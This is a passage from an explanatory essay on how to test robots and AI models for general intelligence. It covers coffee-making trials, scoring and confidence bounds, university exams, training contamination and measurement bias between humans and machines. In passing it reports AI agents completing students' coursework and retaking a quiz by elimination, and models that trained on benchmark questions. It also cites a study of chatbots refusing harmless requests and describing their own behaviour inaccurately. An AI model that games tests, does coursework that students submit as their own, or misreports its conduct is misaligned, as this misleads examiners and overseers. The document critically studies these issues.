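Scoring rules can change the result just as much. Figure's robot put away all the toys in 40 percent of its attempts, and the company gave no partial credit. If there were 14 toys and the robot had the same independent chance with each, it would have put away about 94 percent of individual toys (0.94 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 0.4). An honest report could give either 40 or 94 percent for the same behaviour. Physical Intelligence gave partial credit when scoring π0.5. Its headline rates of 83 and 94 percent are averages over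 parts of a task, such as the share of objects that reached their proper place, so they are not comparable with Figure's 56 percent.

Hu and colleagues used thresholds suited to testing movement. Pushing a box counted as a success if the box moved at least 30 centimetres, and walking to an object counted if the robot stopped within a metre of it. The hard part of making coffee comes after the robot reaches the mug, so stopping within a metre of it would not show that the robot can do the task.

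### Judges and missing attempts

Hall had the robot make coffee to the householder's taste, but householders may disagree about whether a lukewarm cup is acceptable. Testers can settle part of this by measuring. The company Figure graded towels by the distance between their corners and checked whether the pillows and duvet had reached the top third of the bed. Coffee testers could also record temperature, volume and spills, and have at least two people score the taste separately.

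The judges should also be independent of the maker. When Figure introduced the robot it later used in the 30 homes, The Decoder observed that all demonstrations had come from the company. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the September evaluation as blind. If this means that the judges did not know which version of the model was running, it protects the comparison between versions from bias but does not make the judges independent of Figure.

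The easiest way to manufacture a pass is to leave failures unpublished. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a film from December 2026 in which a robot prepares a burger and cleans up in one continuous take, which the company sped up to four times normal speed. A continuous take rules out splicing together the good moments of several attempts, but viewers also need to know how many takes the company recorded, since even an unreliable robot succeeds occasionally.

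Selective stopping works in a similar way. *RoboArena* is a ranking system in which volunteers compare pairs of robot-control programs. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. A team that stops whenever it is doing badly can raise its ranking without falsifying any results.

The remedy is to announce the number of attempts in advance and publish every one. Figure's published counts include its failures, which is a great improvement on a single film. The company also released about four hours of video, but that is probably too short to show the full trial at normal speed. In one demonstration the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels, and at that pace the 87 successful towel attempts alone would take more than seven hours.

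### How much a run of successes proves

Even with fair rules, a few successes leave the true success rate very uncertain. If a robot succeeds in a proportion *p* of homes, it will succeed in all of *n* randomly chosen homes with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

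After one success in one home, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the robot's success rate is 5 percent, because a robot that fails in 19 homes out of 20 would still produce this result one time in 20. Ten successes in ten homes raise the bound to 74 percent, and 30 in 30 raise it to about 90 percent. A single failure in those 30 lowers it to about 85 percent. To support a claim of 95 percent, the robot must succeed in 59 homes without a failure.

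These bounds hold only for homes like those in the sample. Thirty successes in new Californian flats don't establish how often the machine would succeed in old farmhouses.

Repeated attempts in one home also provide less evidence than attempts in different homes. Hu and colleagues' robot successfully crouched under a table in all 60 real attempts. If those attempts were independent, the lower bound on its success rate would be 95 percent. But they took place in only six homes, with ten attempts in each. The robot succeeded ten times in a row in all six homes, so the lower bound on the proportion of homes where it would do so is just 61 percent.

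Figure's 420 attempts came from 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. Statisticians correct for such clustering with a "design effect", equal to 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per home and *r* is the correlation between results in the same home. If *r* were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.6, and the 420 attempts would carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. The lower bound on Figure's 56 percent would fall from about 52 to about 49 percent. This drop is modest because 30 homes is a fair number, and the correction would matter far more if a company filmed all 420 attempts in one kitchen.

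### Separating homes, machines and judges

Testers cannot tell from a reliability figure alone what to improve. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, divides the inconsistency in scores among its sources. In a coffee test, these would include the home, the coffee machine and the judge. Testers first run a study to estimate how much each source contributes, then work out which design would reduce the error most.

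Suppose that judges mark each run out of 100, and that for one robot the variance is 400 points between homes, 225 between machines, 25 between judges and 100 from everything else. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so homes typically shift the score by 20 points and judges by 5.) Averaging over several homes divides the homes' part by the number of homes, and the same holds for the other sources:

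error variance = 400/homes + 225/machines + 25/judges + 100/runs

The square root of this total gives the typical error in the robot's average score. With these invented figures, the possible designs compare as follows:

| Design | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run in one home, with one machine and one judge | 750 | 27 points |
| Ten runs in the same home, with the same machine and judge | 660 | 26 points |
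| One run in each of ten homes, with the same machine and judge | 300 | 17 points |
| One run in each of ten homes, each with its own machine, and one judge | 97.5 | 10 points |
| One run in each of ten homes, each with its own machine and judge | 75 | 9 points |

Making ten cups in one kitchen reduces the error only slightly compared with making one. Much of the error also remains if a company takes its favourite machine from home to home, even if it visits many homes. Extra judges would help little in this example, but they would matter more if people disagreed strongly about what makes a good cup.

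If every home keeps its own machine, however, testers cannot tell whether the kitchen or the machine caused a low score. To separate the two, they must test some machines in several homes. They also need several robots to tell whether a kitchen is difficult for robots in general or for this robot in particular. The second kind of difficulty, an interaction between robot and home, can reverse the ranking of two robots from one house to another.

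### What robots have done since 2013

MIT's IkeaBot shows that assembling one table can establish little about a machine's general intelligence. In 2013 Ross Knepper and colleagues had two small wheeled robots autonomously assemble a Lack side table, one of Ikea's simplest products. The robots' software worked out how the parts fitted together from descriptions of their shapes, and one robot had a special tool for screwing in the legs. But they worked in a laboratory where a motion-capture system tracked them and the parts, so they didn't have to cope with an ordinary room or find the parts using their own vision.

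Thirteen years later, Rivière and Denain still placed Ikea assembly at the "early research stage", their lowest category. Their task was harder. The robot had to assemble a piece comparable to a dressing table, of a model it had not been trained on, in at most four times as long as an average person would take, and the result had to be sturdy enough for normal use. The closest attempt they found was a Berkeley robot that positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws.

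Figure's first well-known coffee demonstration, in January 2024, was similarly narrow. When a person asked for coffee, the Figure 01 humanoid put a pod into a machine, closed the lid and pressed the button. The company said the robot learned this from about ten hours of video of people making coffee. The demonstration met two of Hall's conditions, a spoken request and a finished cup. The machine, pod and mug were already in front of the robot, so it did not have to find a kitchen or supplies, and it did not carry the coffee to another room.

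ELLMER, a robot arm with seven joints, came closer to Hall's idea of solving problems in the kitchen. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the arm takes a spoken instruction and looks for a mug, working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio, and adjusts if someone moves the mug. This covers finding equipment and recovering from surprises, but not walking in from the front door or delivering the coffee to another room. The announcement gives no success rate, so the calculation above cannot be done for ELLMER.

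π0.5 met the condition that Figure 01 and IkeaBot had missed. Its robots, which had arms and a mobile base, entered homes absent from the training data, where they put dishes in the sink, made beds and cleared bedroom floors. People sometimes interfered while the robots worked, and the robots adapted. Physical Intelligence also released films of failures and acknowledged frequent mistakes, both in movement and in judging what to do next. But it did not test coffee-making, and putting a cup in a sink is much easier than finding out how someone else's coffee machine works.

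Helix 2.5 offers the clearest count of complete chores in unfamiliar homes. In 140 attempts at each chore, its robots succeeded 87 times at folding towels, 56 times at tidying toys and 94 times at making a bed. Park also reports on a comparison model with the same design and chore training, but without the pretraining on human behaviour. It completed only 35 of 420 attempts, or 8 percent, so the pretraining clearly helped in new homes. Figure's robots met the conditions of an unfamiliar home and no physical rescue, but they did not have to question a householder or discover how an appliance worked.

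A coffee test would join many such stages, and failures accumulate. If the stages were independent, a robot that completed each of ten stages 95 percent of the time would finish all ten only 60 percent of the time. HALO's results suggest the actual rate can be lower than this kind of calculation predicts. In simulation, its robot succeeded 91 percent of the time at passing through a half-open door and 98 percent at walking to an object. Multiplying these gives 89 percent, but the robot did both in sequence only 71 percent of the time.

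The first action often left the robot facing the wrong way, with its next target out of view. In five of ten attempts in one real home, it successfully crouched under a table, walked to a box and pushed it. In three of the failures, it ended the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never brought the box into view. Hu and colleagues proposed adding the ability to turn and search, which the coffee test requires from the start. HALO met the condition of an unfamiliar home and understood spoken-style requests, but it had trained in simulated living rooms, offices and bedrooms, and none of its six skills involved grasping anything.

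None of these robots attempted Hall's whole protocol, from the knock at the door to the cup in another room. Their partial successes do not together amount to a pass either, because one robot opened unfamiliar drawers and a different one entered 30 unfamiliar homes. Still, a complete pass no longer looks remote. Rivière and Denain wrote in February 2026 that robots had rarely shown they could transfer skills to new settings, and within ten months Figure and Apple had both published substantial trials in new homes.

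### What a cup of coffee leaves out

Even a complete pass would sample only some abilities. Test designers check this with a content analysis, listing what a task requires and comparing the list with the construct they want to measure. The comparison below uses Hall's full protocol and a coffee machine unfamiliar to the robot. It favors the test, because a robot with enough practice may replace some of the listed abilities with routine. If a pod machine were already on the counter, several entries in the middle column would disappear.

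| Ability | What making the coffee requires | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Recognising a mug, a tin and a coffee machine among clutter | Interpreting graphs, technical drawings or medical scans |
| Finding the way | Getting from the front door to the kitchen and on to another room | Using a map or planning a long journey |
| Handling objects | Opening cupboards, pouring, pressing buttons and carrying a full cup | Sewing, surgery or work with power tools |
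| Language | Explaining the visit, asking short questions and understanding the answers | Following a long argument, writing an essay or translating |
| Planning | Putting a few dozen actions in order and changing them if the milk has run out | Managing a project for months with competing aims |
| Memory | Remembering the order and the location of supplies for several minutes | Recalling last week's events and using them today |
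| Learning | Working out an unfamiliar coffee machine | Mastering a school subject, a language or a trade |
| Reasoning with numbers | Judging amounts of coffee and water | Algebra, statistics or a household budget |
| Abstract reasoning | Simple cause and effect, such as why no water is coming out | Finding the rule in a new pattern or proving a theorem |
| Knowledge | Where people keep things and how they take their coffee | Law, history, medicine or physics |
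| Dealing with people | Being polite to one host who has agreed to the visit | Negotiating, teaching or noticing deception |

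## Judging coursework and degrees as evidence

A university degree tests much of what making a cup of coffee does not. It takes years, spans dozens of courses and usually includes essays, calculations, laboratory work and group projects. That breadth makes it easy to see why Goertzel would accept a robot's degree as proof of general intelligence. Employers also know from experience roughly what to expect of human graduates, but that experience doesn't tell them what to expect of a machine with the same degree.

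### What an employer can infer from a degree

An exam tests only a small part of what a student has learned. Suppose a course teaches several hundred facts and methods, a student has mastered 80 percent of them, and the exam tests ten at random. Her score will typically be about 13 points away from 80. Over a degree of 40 such courses, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the typical error in her average falls to about 2 points. The degree is therefore a far more reliable measure of how well she knows the syllabus than any one exam.

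Employers seldom want only that knowledge. A bank that hires a history graduate hopes that she will finish long tasks, take criticism and get on with colleagues, even though it has no use for her knowledge of history. Few exams test these abilities, but people find it hard to graduate without them. A student starts out ignorant of most of the course, so a good final mark means that she learned it. To do so, she had to keep working through dull weeks, correct the mistakes her tutors found and finish projects with classmates she hadn't chosen. According to a committee report from MIT (2026) on AI in teaching, students pick up much of this outside any syllabus, including how to "persevere through difficulty", by living and working together.

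The economist Michael Spence gave another reason in 1973. Even a degree that taught nothing useful could reveal ability, but only if able people found it easier to earn. Weaker candidates would then decide that it wasn't worth the effort, so employers could safely pay graduates more.

AI has already weakened these inferences for human students. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) describes Igor Chirikov's analysis of the marks of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university. After ChatGPT arrived, A grades rose by nearly a third in certain courses, and the rise was most common where students did written work at home. At Brown University, the economist Roberto Serrano suspected that most of his class had used AI on a take-home midterm, so he held the final in person. FlowingData discusses the marks, which were much lower. A mark for unsupervised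 work may now partly measure the software the student used.

### Which inferences survive when the student is a model

A language model learns from a vast collection of text that includes textbooks, lecture notes and past exams. This training usually ends before anyone enters the model for a course, so the model has in effect covered the syllabus before the first lecture. Its exam score can still indicate how well it would do on the rest of the subject. A model that correctly answers 90 percent of randomly chosen thermodynamics questions will probably do about as well on others of the same kind, unless it trained on the exam questions.

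A good mark no longer shows that the candidate learned anything during the course. *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports that an early ChatGPT scored as low as 20 out of 100 on engineering coursework. The instructor gave one of its ethics answers 12 points out of 30 and thought it read like the work of a student who had done none of the class readings but had once taken a general ethics course. Like that student, a language model relies on general knowledge it had before the course, and a better model could earn full marks in the same way.

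Persistence is also hard to infer. In November 2026, Jung gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's new college entrance exam (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). The model answered all 74 correctly in less than five minutes, by its own estimate. Korean pupils who score this well have usually studied for years. The model may also be able to work on a difficult project for a month, but five minutes of correct answers are no evidence that it can.

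A model can write every part of a group report without classmates, so even an excellent report is not evidence that it can divide up work or settle a disagreement. Spence's argument also fails, because entering a trained model for one more course costs very little whether or not it has the other abilities an employer wants.

### Entrance examinations from 2011 to 2026

The Todai Robot Project shows that software can score well on exams without the abilities that people usually need to do so. Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the project in 2011, under the mathematician Noriko Arai, to build software that could pass the University of Tokyo (Todai) entrance exam. Its researchers developed separate systems for subjects such as mathematics, physics, English and history, and sometimes modified or annotated the questions first, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science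 Exams* (2019). By 2015 the project's score was above the human median and high enough for 472 of Japan's 581 private universities, but below the average of the applicants Tokyo admitted.

Arai didn't think that the software understood what it read. In a 2017 TED talk she said that no AI of the time, including her own, could read, although such systems were very good at searching and optimising. The attempt on the entrance exam had ended in 2016, partly because it was hard to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". An admissions officer who saw the same marks from a human applicant would have assumed that the applicant could read.

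Later language models passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, which Arai's systems could not do. Since 2024 the Tokyo company LifePrompt has given ChatGPT each year's new entrance papers. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* reports that it scored 66 percent in 2024, 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026 on the national test that most applicants take first. It failed the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2024 and passed in 2025. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that in the latest round it scored 503 out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities, while the best human applicants scored 453 and 434 respectively. Teachers from the Kawaijuku cram school marked ChatGPT's written answers.

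These results are stronger evidence than Todai's because one general model did what used to take a collection of special programs. Arai's verdict on the software of 2017 therefore doesn't automatically apply to this model. Still, its scores were strangely uneven. The Inquirer reported 90 percent in English but only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history. Someone who knew only that a student had outscored every other applicant would expect that student to write a decent history essay.

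### Models in university courses

A course usually requires more than an entrance exam does. *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023) summarises an early trial by Deshpande and Szefer, in which ChatGPT handled general concepts in introductory computer engineering but could not have passed the course, because it struggled with hands-on laboratory work and could not process or produce images.

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, tested many more courses but only some of the work in them. They collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and asked GPT-4 each question in eight ways. The most common of the eight answers was right for 65.8 percent of questions. At least one of the eight was right for 85.1 percent, but a student would need some knowledge of the subject to pick it out. GPT-4 passed 80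 percent of the sampled first-year engineering courses with a pass mark of 50 percent, and 40 percent of them with a pass mark of 70 percent.

A student who fails one required course in five doesn't graduate, so even the more generous result falls short of a degree. Borges and colleagues also excluded laboratory work and projects, because these have no single correct answer, and every question with a diagram or graph. About 57 percent of the material they collected did not qualify. The questions came from previous years, so GPT-4 might have trained on some of them.

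In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) included the projects. In autumn 2024 they gave the free version of ChatGPT all 115 pieces of work from a third-year course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois. The table shows ChatGPT's best results and the weights that reproduce both overall marks.

| Part of the course | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
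|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Homework | 20% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Examinations | 50% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.2% | 85.0% |

ChatGPT earned a B, as did the average student, but its high exam marks made up for much weaker projects. If projects had counted for 60 percent and the other parts had shrunk in proportion, ChatGPT would have scored about 75 percent and the class about 83. The model's project code basically did what it should but handled errors badly. Its reports contained precise figures with no justification, such as a settling time of 2.3 seconds.

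For these results, the researchers also did some of the work a student would normally do. They pasted in each question with lecture notes on exactly the concepts it tested, so the model did not have to find the right notes, keep track of deadlines or notice that an assignment existed.

Newer agents can do some of these chores. Teachers at California's community colleges have reported AI tools that log in to Canvas, a widely used teaching platform, and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments, according to CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent named Einstein drew particular attention in early 2026. 404 Media's *What's the point of school when AI can do your homework?* treats it as a warning to schools that students increasingly value for the diploma. When a journalist tried Einstein on a free statistics course, it finished eight modules and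 seven quizzes in under an hour, with a perfect final score.

Einstein took one of those quizzes 15 times. If a quiz offers four options per question, repeats the same questions and shows which answers were wrong, someone who knows no statistics can get full marks by the fourth try through elimination. An examiner should therefore look at the first attempt as well as the best one.

By August 2026, MIT's committee had judged that AI could produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and programming. The Illinois marks are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can do written work. But the committee was advising teachers and did not enrol a model in a degree. Its judgement also concerned only written work, so it does not show whether a machine could set up an experiment in a laboratory.

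Some universities have enrolled AI systems as students. AI for Education's *University Enrolls the first AI Students* describes how Ferris State University in Michigan admitted two, Ann and Fry, to attend classes and submit assignments alongside human freshmen. The purpose was to learn what student life is like, especially for people studying remotely. Min (2025), in *This AI successfully applied to become an art student*, reports that the University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted an AI named Flynn to its digital art programme, where it can attend classes, receive critiques and earn grades. This is close to the kind of attendance Goertzel had in mind. But evidence of ability has to come from the work these systems do after admission, not from the university's decision to admit them.

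Researchers can also simulate attendance. In *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025), an agent plays a student on a virtual campus and must go to the right place at the right time to carry out its tasks. This tests some of the organisation that the Illinois researchers supplied, though lecture halls are easier to find on a virtual campus than on a real one.

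### Detecting training exposure

Reisner (2025) reports in *Chatbots Are Cheating on Their Benchmark Tests* that AI programs train on questions that people later use to test them. A model may have trained on the exact question and its answer, on the same question with different numbers, or only on a textbook chapter about the topic. The chapter is ordinary education, but the exact answer can make the question worthless as a test. An examiner outside the company needs other checks, because searching the training data for exam questions requires the maker's cooperation, and a search for matching words will miss translations and paraphrases.

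The most direct way to prevent a model from recalling answers is to write new questions after its training has ended, keep them off the internet and switch off its web search. The Japanese and Korean trials used new exam papers, which largely rules out recall of the exact questions. But each year's entrance exam is designed to resemble earlier ones, so a model trained on decades of past papers has still had a lot of relevant practice.

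Suppose an examiner gives a model 200 published questions and 200 new ones, and it scores 90 percent on the published set and 75 percent on the new one. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, since the margin of error on it is about 7 points. With only 30 questions in each set, the margin would be about 19 points, and chance could explain the same gap.

The model may have scored lower on the new questions because they are harder. To check, the examiner gives both sets to students who have seen neither, and they average 70 percent on the old set and 65 percent on the new one. If the new set is also 5 points harder for the model, the model should have scored about 80 percent on the old questions without having seen them before. Its actual score was 10 points higher, and that difference is the examiner's best estimate of the effect of exposure.

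This small advantage could hide a lot of memorising. Suppose the model had memorised the answers to a random half of the old questions and got its usual 80 percent of the others right. It would score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90 percent, as observed. A stronger model that would score 95 percent unaided would gain only 5 points by memorising every answer, so exposure becomes harder to detect as models improve.

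The model still scored 75 percent on questions it had never seen, 10 points above the students, so the drop from 90 percent doesn't show that it merely memorises. We also can't tell from the drop whether the model had stored particular answers or was just used to the style of the old papers. The examiner can conclude that 75 percent is the better estimate of how it will do on further new questions, and that the 90 percent score should not be used in advertising.

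Altered versions of old questions can help separate these explanations. Changing the numbers rules out a memorised answer but not a memorised method. A better alteration changes a condition so that the familiar method gives the wrong result, for instance by adding friction to a problem that normally ignores it. The written part of the Illinois course's final exam was a mild version of this check, since it consisted mainly of midterm problems with small changes. ChatGPT scored 89.8 percent on the midterms and 86.5 percent on that part of the final. A few harder problems could easily explain such a small difference.

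An examiner can also ask follow-up questions aloud. MIT's committee recommends oral exams and conversations about work done at home, mainly so that teachers can find out what students know. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a university course that dropped exams and now grades in-class exercises, reflective writing and a team project that students must defend. The course also requires students to use AI, so passing it now certifies something different from passing it in 2023, when the course policy did not mention AI.

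When the candidate is a model, nobody doubts who wrote the answer, so the conversation has to test something else. An explanation may not be enough, because language models have trained on millions of them. The examiner learns more by asking for a prediction, such as how the result would change if a beam were twice as long, and checking whether it is right.

### Achievement and the ability to learn

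Achievement is what a candidate knows and can do at the time of the test, while the ability to learn is how much the candidate gains from a given amount of instruction. Suppose that one system scores 85 percent before a course and 88 after it, while another goes from 10 to 60. The first would get the better grade even though the second learned far more. In people, achievement and the ability to learn usually go together, because students have limited time and start at roughly similar levels. Models differ widely in what they trained on, which is part of why Ilić and Gignac interpret models' test scores as measures of achievement rather than intelligence.

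The best test of learning uses a subject absent from the training data. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. A person who had studied the same materials translated better than the models did. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. Models can therefore learn some things from a book they are given, although translation relies on skills they already have in other languages. An examiner could go further by inventing a legal code or a branch of algebra and teaching it over a term with exercises and corrections.

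ChatGPT did less well on a smaller test of this kind at Illinois. The students had received solutions to the midterm problems before the final, so Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same solutions. Its score on the final hardly improved, although it had 13.5 points left to gain on the written part and the new problems closely resembled the solved ones. The researchers concluded that the model was poor at using worked solutions to solve similar problems. It was an old model, and the experiment would be easy to repeat on a current one.

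A delayed retest shows what a student has retained, since one who crams for an exam may have forgotten most of the material by the following spring. A model that its makers leave unchanged will have the same knowledge of thermodynamics in six months, so repeating the thermodynamics exam would add nothing. The delay is informative only for things the model encountered during the course, such as a lecturer's own notation or a correction to its first essay. Examiners should test the model on these after a few months, in a new conversation, and decide beforehand whether it may consult its saved notes, as they would decide whether students may bring a notebook.

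### Human graduates train for examinations too

Defenders of the degree test can object that these checks apply a double standard. Kawaijuku, which marked ChatGPT's answers, is itself a business that prepares students for the same exams. Training can also change what human students mean when they say they have learned something. Morihata (2026), in *Impact of introducing "Informatics I" to the common university entrance examination*, analysed a questionnaire that the University of Tokyo has given to every first-year student since 2006. A 2013 curriculum reform that did not change the entrance exams produced no sudden change in what students said they had learned. When informatics was added to the national exam in 2025, the share who said they had learned computer science topics rose sharply. Morihata thinks the rise is too large to be a real gain in proficiency, and attributes it to a change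 in what students count as having learned a topic.

Arai's research on students raised a similar worry. After working on the Todai robot, she developed a reading test, which over 40,000 Japanese students took, and concluded that many of them could not properly understand their textbooks. Some people evidently pass exams without the understanding their marks suggest.

The objection is right about knowledge. Nobody dismisses a doctor's knowledge of anatomy because she practised on past papers, and we should also credit a model that answers new anatomy questions correctly. It would also be fair to give human candidates new questions more often. But a diligent pupil works through dozens of past papers, whereas a model may have trained on most of those ever published, along with the solutions, so most "new" questions will be more familiar to the model than to the pupil.

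The objection is much weaker for untested abilities. Even a student who crams has to keep finding out what she got wrong and trying again, so her marks are still some evidence of persistence and of learning from mistakes. A model's training also corrects many errors, but a separate procedure makes those corrections, and the makers normally switch it off before release. The released model may be able to learn within a conversation, as the Kalamang results suggest, but its anatomy mark does not establish that.

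To test whether coursework marks predict how well a model does a job, researchers could grade fifty different models on the same coursework, then give each a month-long job with colleagues and changing instructions. Repeating the study with human graduates would show whether a given mark, such as a B, predicts the same quality of work from a model as from a person.

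## Checking a test for bias between humans and machines

Psychologists call a test biased between two groups if members with equal ability get unequal scores on average. This is narrower than common usage, since many people would call an exam biased if a B predicted better work from human graduates than from models. A gap between the groups' average scores is not bias by itself, because the groups may differ in ability. Adults, for example, outscore ten-year-olds in arithmetic mainly because they know more arithmetic.

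Briggs's tutorial on detecting bias, *Differential Item Functioning*, lists three possible reasons for a gap between two groups' average scores. The groups may differ in the ability itself, some questions may also measure something unintended that favours one group, or one group may have taken the test under worse conditions. Only the last two are bias. Equal averages don't rule out bias, since a test might underrate models by exactly as much as their ability exceeds people's.

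Investigators cannot observe ability directly, so they have to use test scores to judge who is equally able, even though they are checking whether those same scores are fair.

### What must match before scores are comparable

A simple equation describes how a score arises:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone at the zero point of the ability scale. The loading is how many points the expected score rises with each extra unit of ability. The error covers everything else that affects the score and averages zero.

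Suppose a test has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 10 for people, so a person with an ability of 4 can expect 60 points. If the intercept is only 5 for models, a model of the same ability can expect 45, and the test underrates every model by 15 points. If the intercept is the same but the loading is only 5 for models, the test underrates the best models most, by 20 points at an ability of 4 compared with 5 points at an ability of 1.

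A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the construct in the same way in both groups. In 1993, the psychometrician William Meredith defined this strictly, requiring that the whole distribution of scores be the same among test takers of equal ability, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually give several tests or questions to many members of each group and check weaker conditions in order. The table follows the definitions in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* and *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, which apply them to surveys of people.

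| Level of invariance | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests measure which ability | The general pattern, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How ability relates to other things, such as how much it rises with extra training |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average abilities |

Anyone who concludes from test scores that models are now more intelligent than the average person is assuming scalar invariance. The coffee test on its own cannot establish even the configural level, which concerns how several measures go together, because a test with one task has only one measure.

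### Human tests given to language models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Test designers choose and calibrate their questions for a particular human population, and the questions are not guaranteed to measure the same thing outside it.

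Their worked example comes from a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks how far respondents agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25. Squaring these standardised loadings gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which was 36 percent in people and about 6 percent in GPT-4.

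The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a hundred different people taking the test. The runs differ only because the model chooses its answers with some randomness. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, her answers would also vary, but that variation would have little to do with how personalities differ between people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They add that invariance also failed in earlier work that had models play different characters to create variety.

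Other research on questionnaires has produced mixed results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes models whose answers grouped by the direction in which items were scored rather than by the traits the items should measure. It notes that this pattern is a strong warning but not a formal test of invariance. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that a method based on models' free writing largely recovered the structure of human values, so the questionnaire format may cause some of the problem.

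Configural invariance can also hold. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models imitated particular people, and their answers to a personality questionnaire often had the same structure as those people's answers. In some conditions the structures matched only after the researchers removed certain items, and in at least one they did not match. But the models had been given information about real people who differed from one another, so the result does not show that models have personalities of their own with a human structure.

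*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to such checks altogether, because researchers often fail to establish invariance even between human populations. That observation is fair, but it counts equally against careless comparisons of people. A test's failure to work the same way in two countries doesn't justify using it to compare people with machines.

The personality results are a reason to check ability tests for invariance, but they don't show that ability tests fail in the same way. A personality questionnaire collects self-descriptions, and a model can produce a human-looking profile by accident. If half the items are reverse-scored and a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, its average score is 3, close to the human average on most traits. An arithmetic problem has a right answer, and a model will not find it through a habit of agreeing.

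Sühr and colleagues also argue that the same total score on an ability test may mean different things for two models, even without a comparison with people. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a gain of 10 percentage points in law therefore counts as much as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. A company can raise its model's total by training it further on law, but it would be odd to say that this had raised the model's general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can still rank models usefully, especially models trained on the same data.

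Tests designed for AI also need evidence that they measure what they claim to. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and the answers formed five highly reliable factors. But the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters judged it slightly more guarded. This study also concerns self-description, but an ability test designed for AI could have the same fault if nobody compared its scores with anything outside the test.

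### Testing one question at a time

A test may be fair overall and still contain unfair questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal overall ability but from different groups succeed on it at different rates. The most common check, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts test takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band.

Suppose that 100 humans and 100 models fall into the same band, and that 70 of the humans and 40 of the models solve a particular question. The humans' odds of success are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the models' odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

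delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 1.25 ≈ −2.9

The minus sign means the question was harder for the models than for humans with the same total score. ETS treats a delta of less than 1 in either direction as negligible and one of more than 1.5 as large. Briggs compared female and male students on 31 mathematics questions, and the most extreme delta was about −1.5, so −2.9 would be very unusual in a test of that kind.

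A full analysis combines several bands. In each band, the analyst multiplies the number of humans who were right by the number of models that were wrong, then divides by the total number of humans and models in the band. If 70 of 100 humans and 40 of 100 models were right, this gives 70 × 60 / 200 = 21. The same calculation for humans who were wrong and models that were right gives 30 × 40 / 200 = 6. If 90 of 100 humans and 80 of 100 models were right in a higher band, the figures are 9 and 4. The combined odds ratio is (21 + 9) / (6 + 4) = 3, and the delta is about −2.6.

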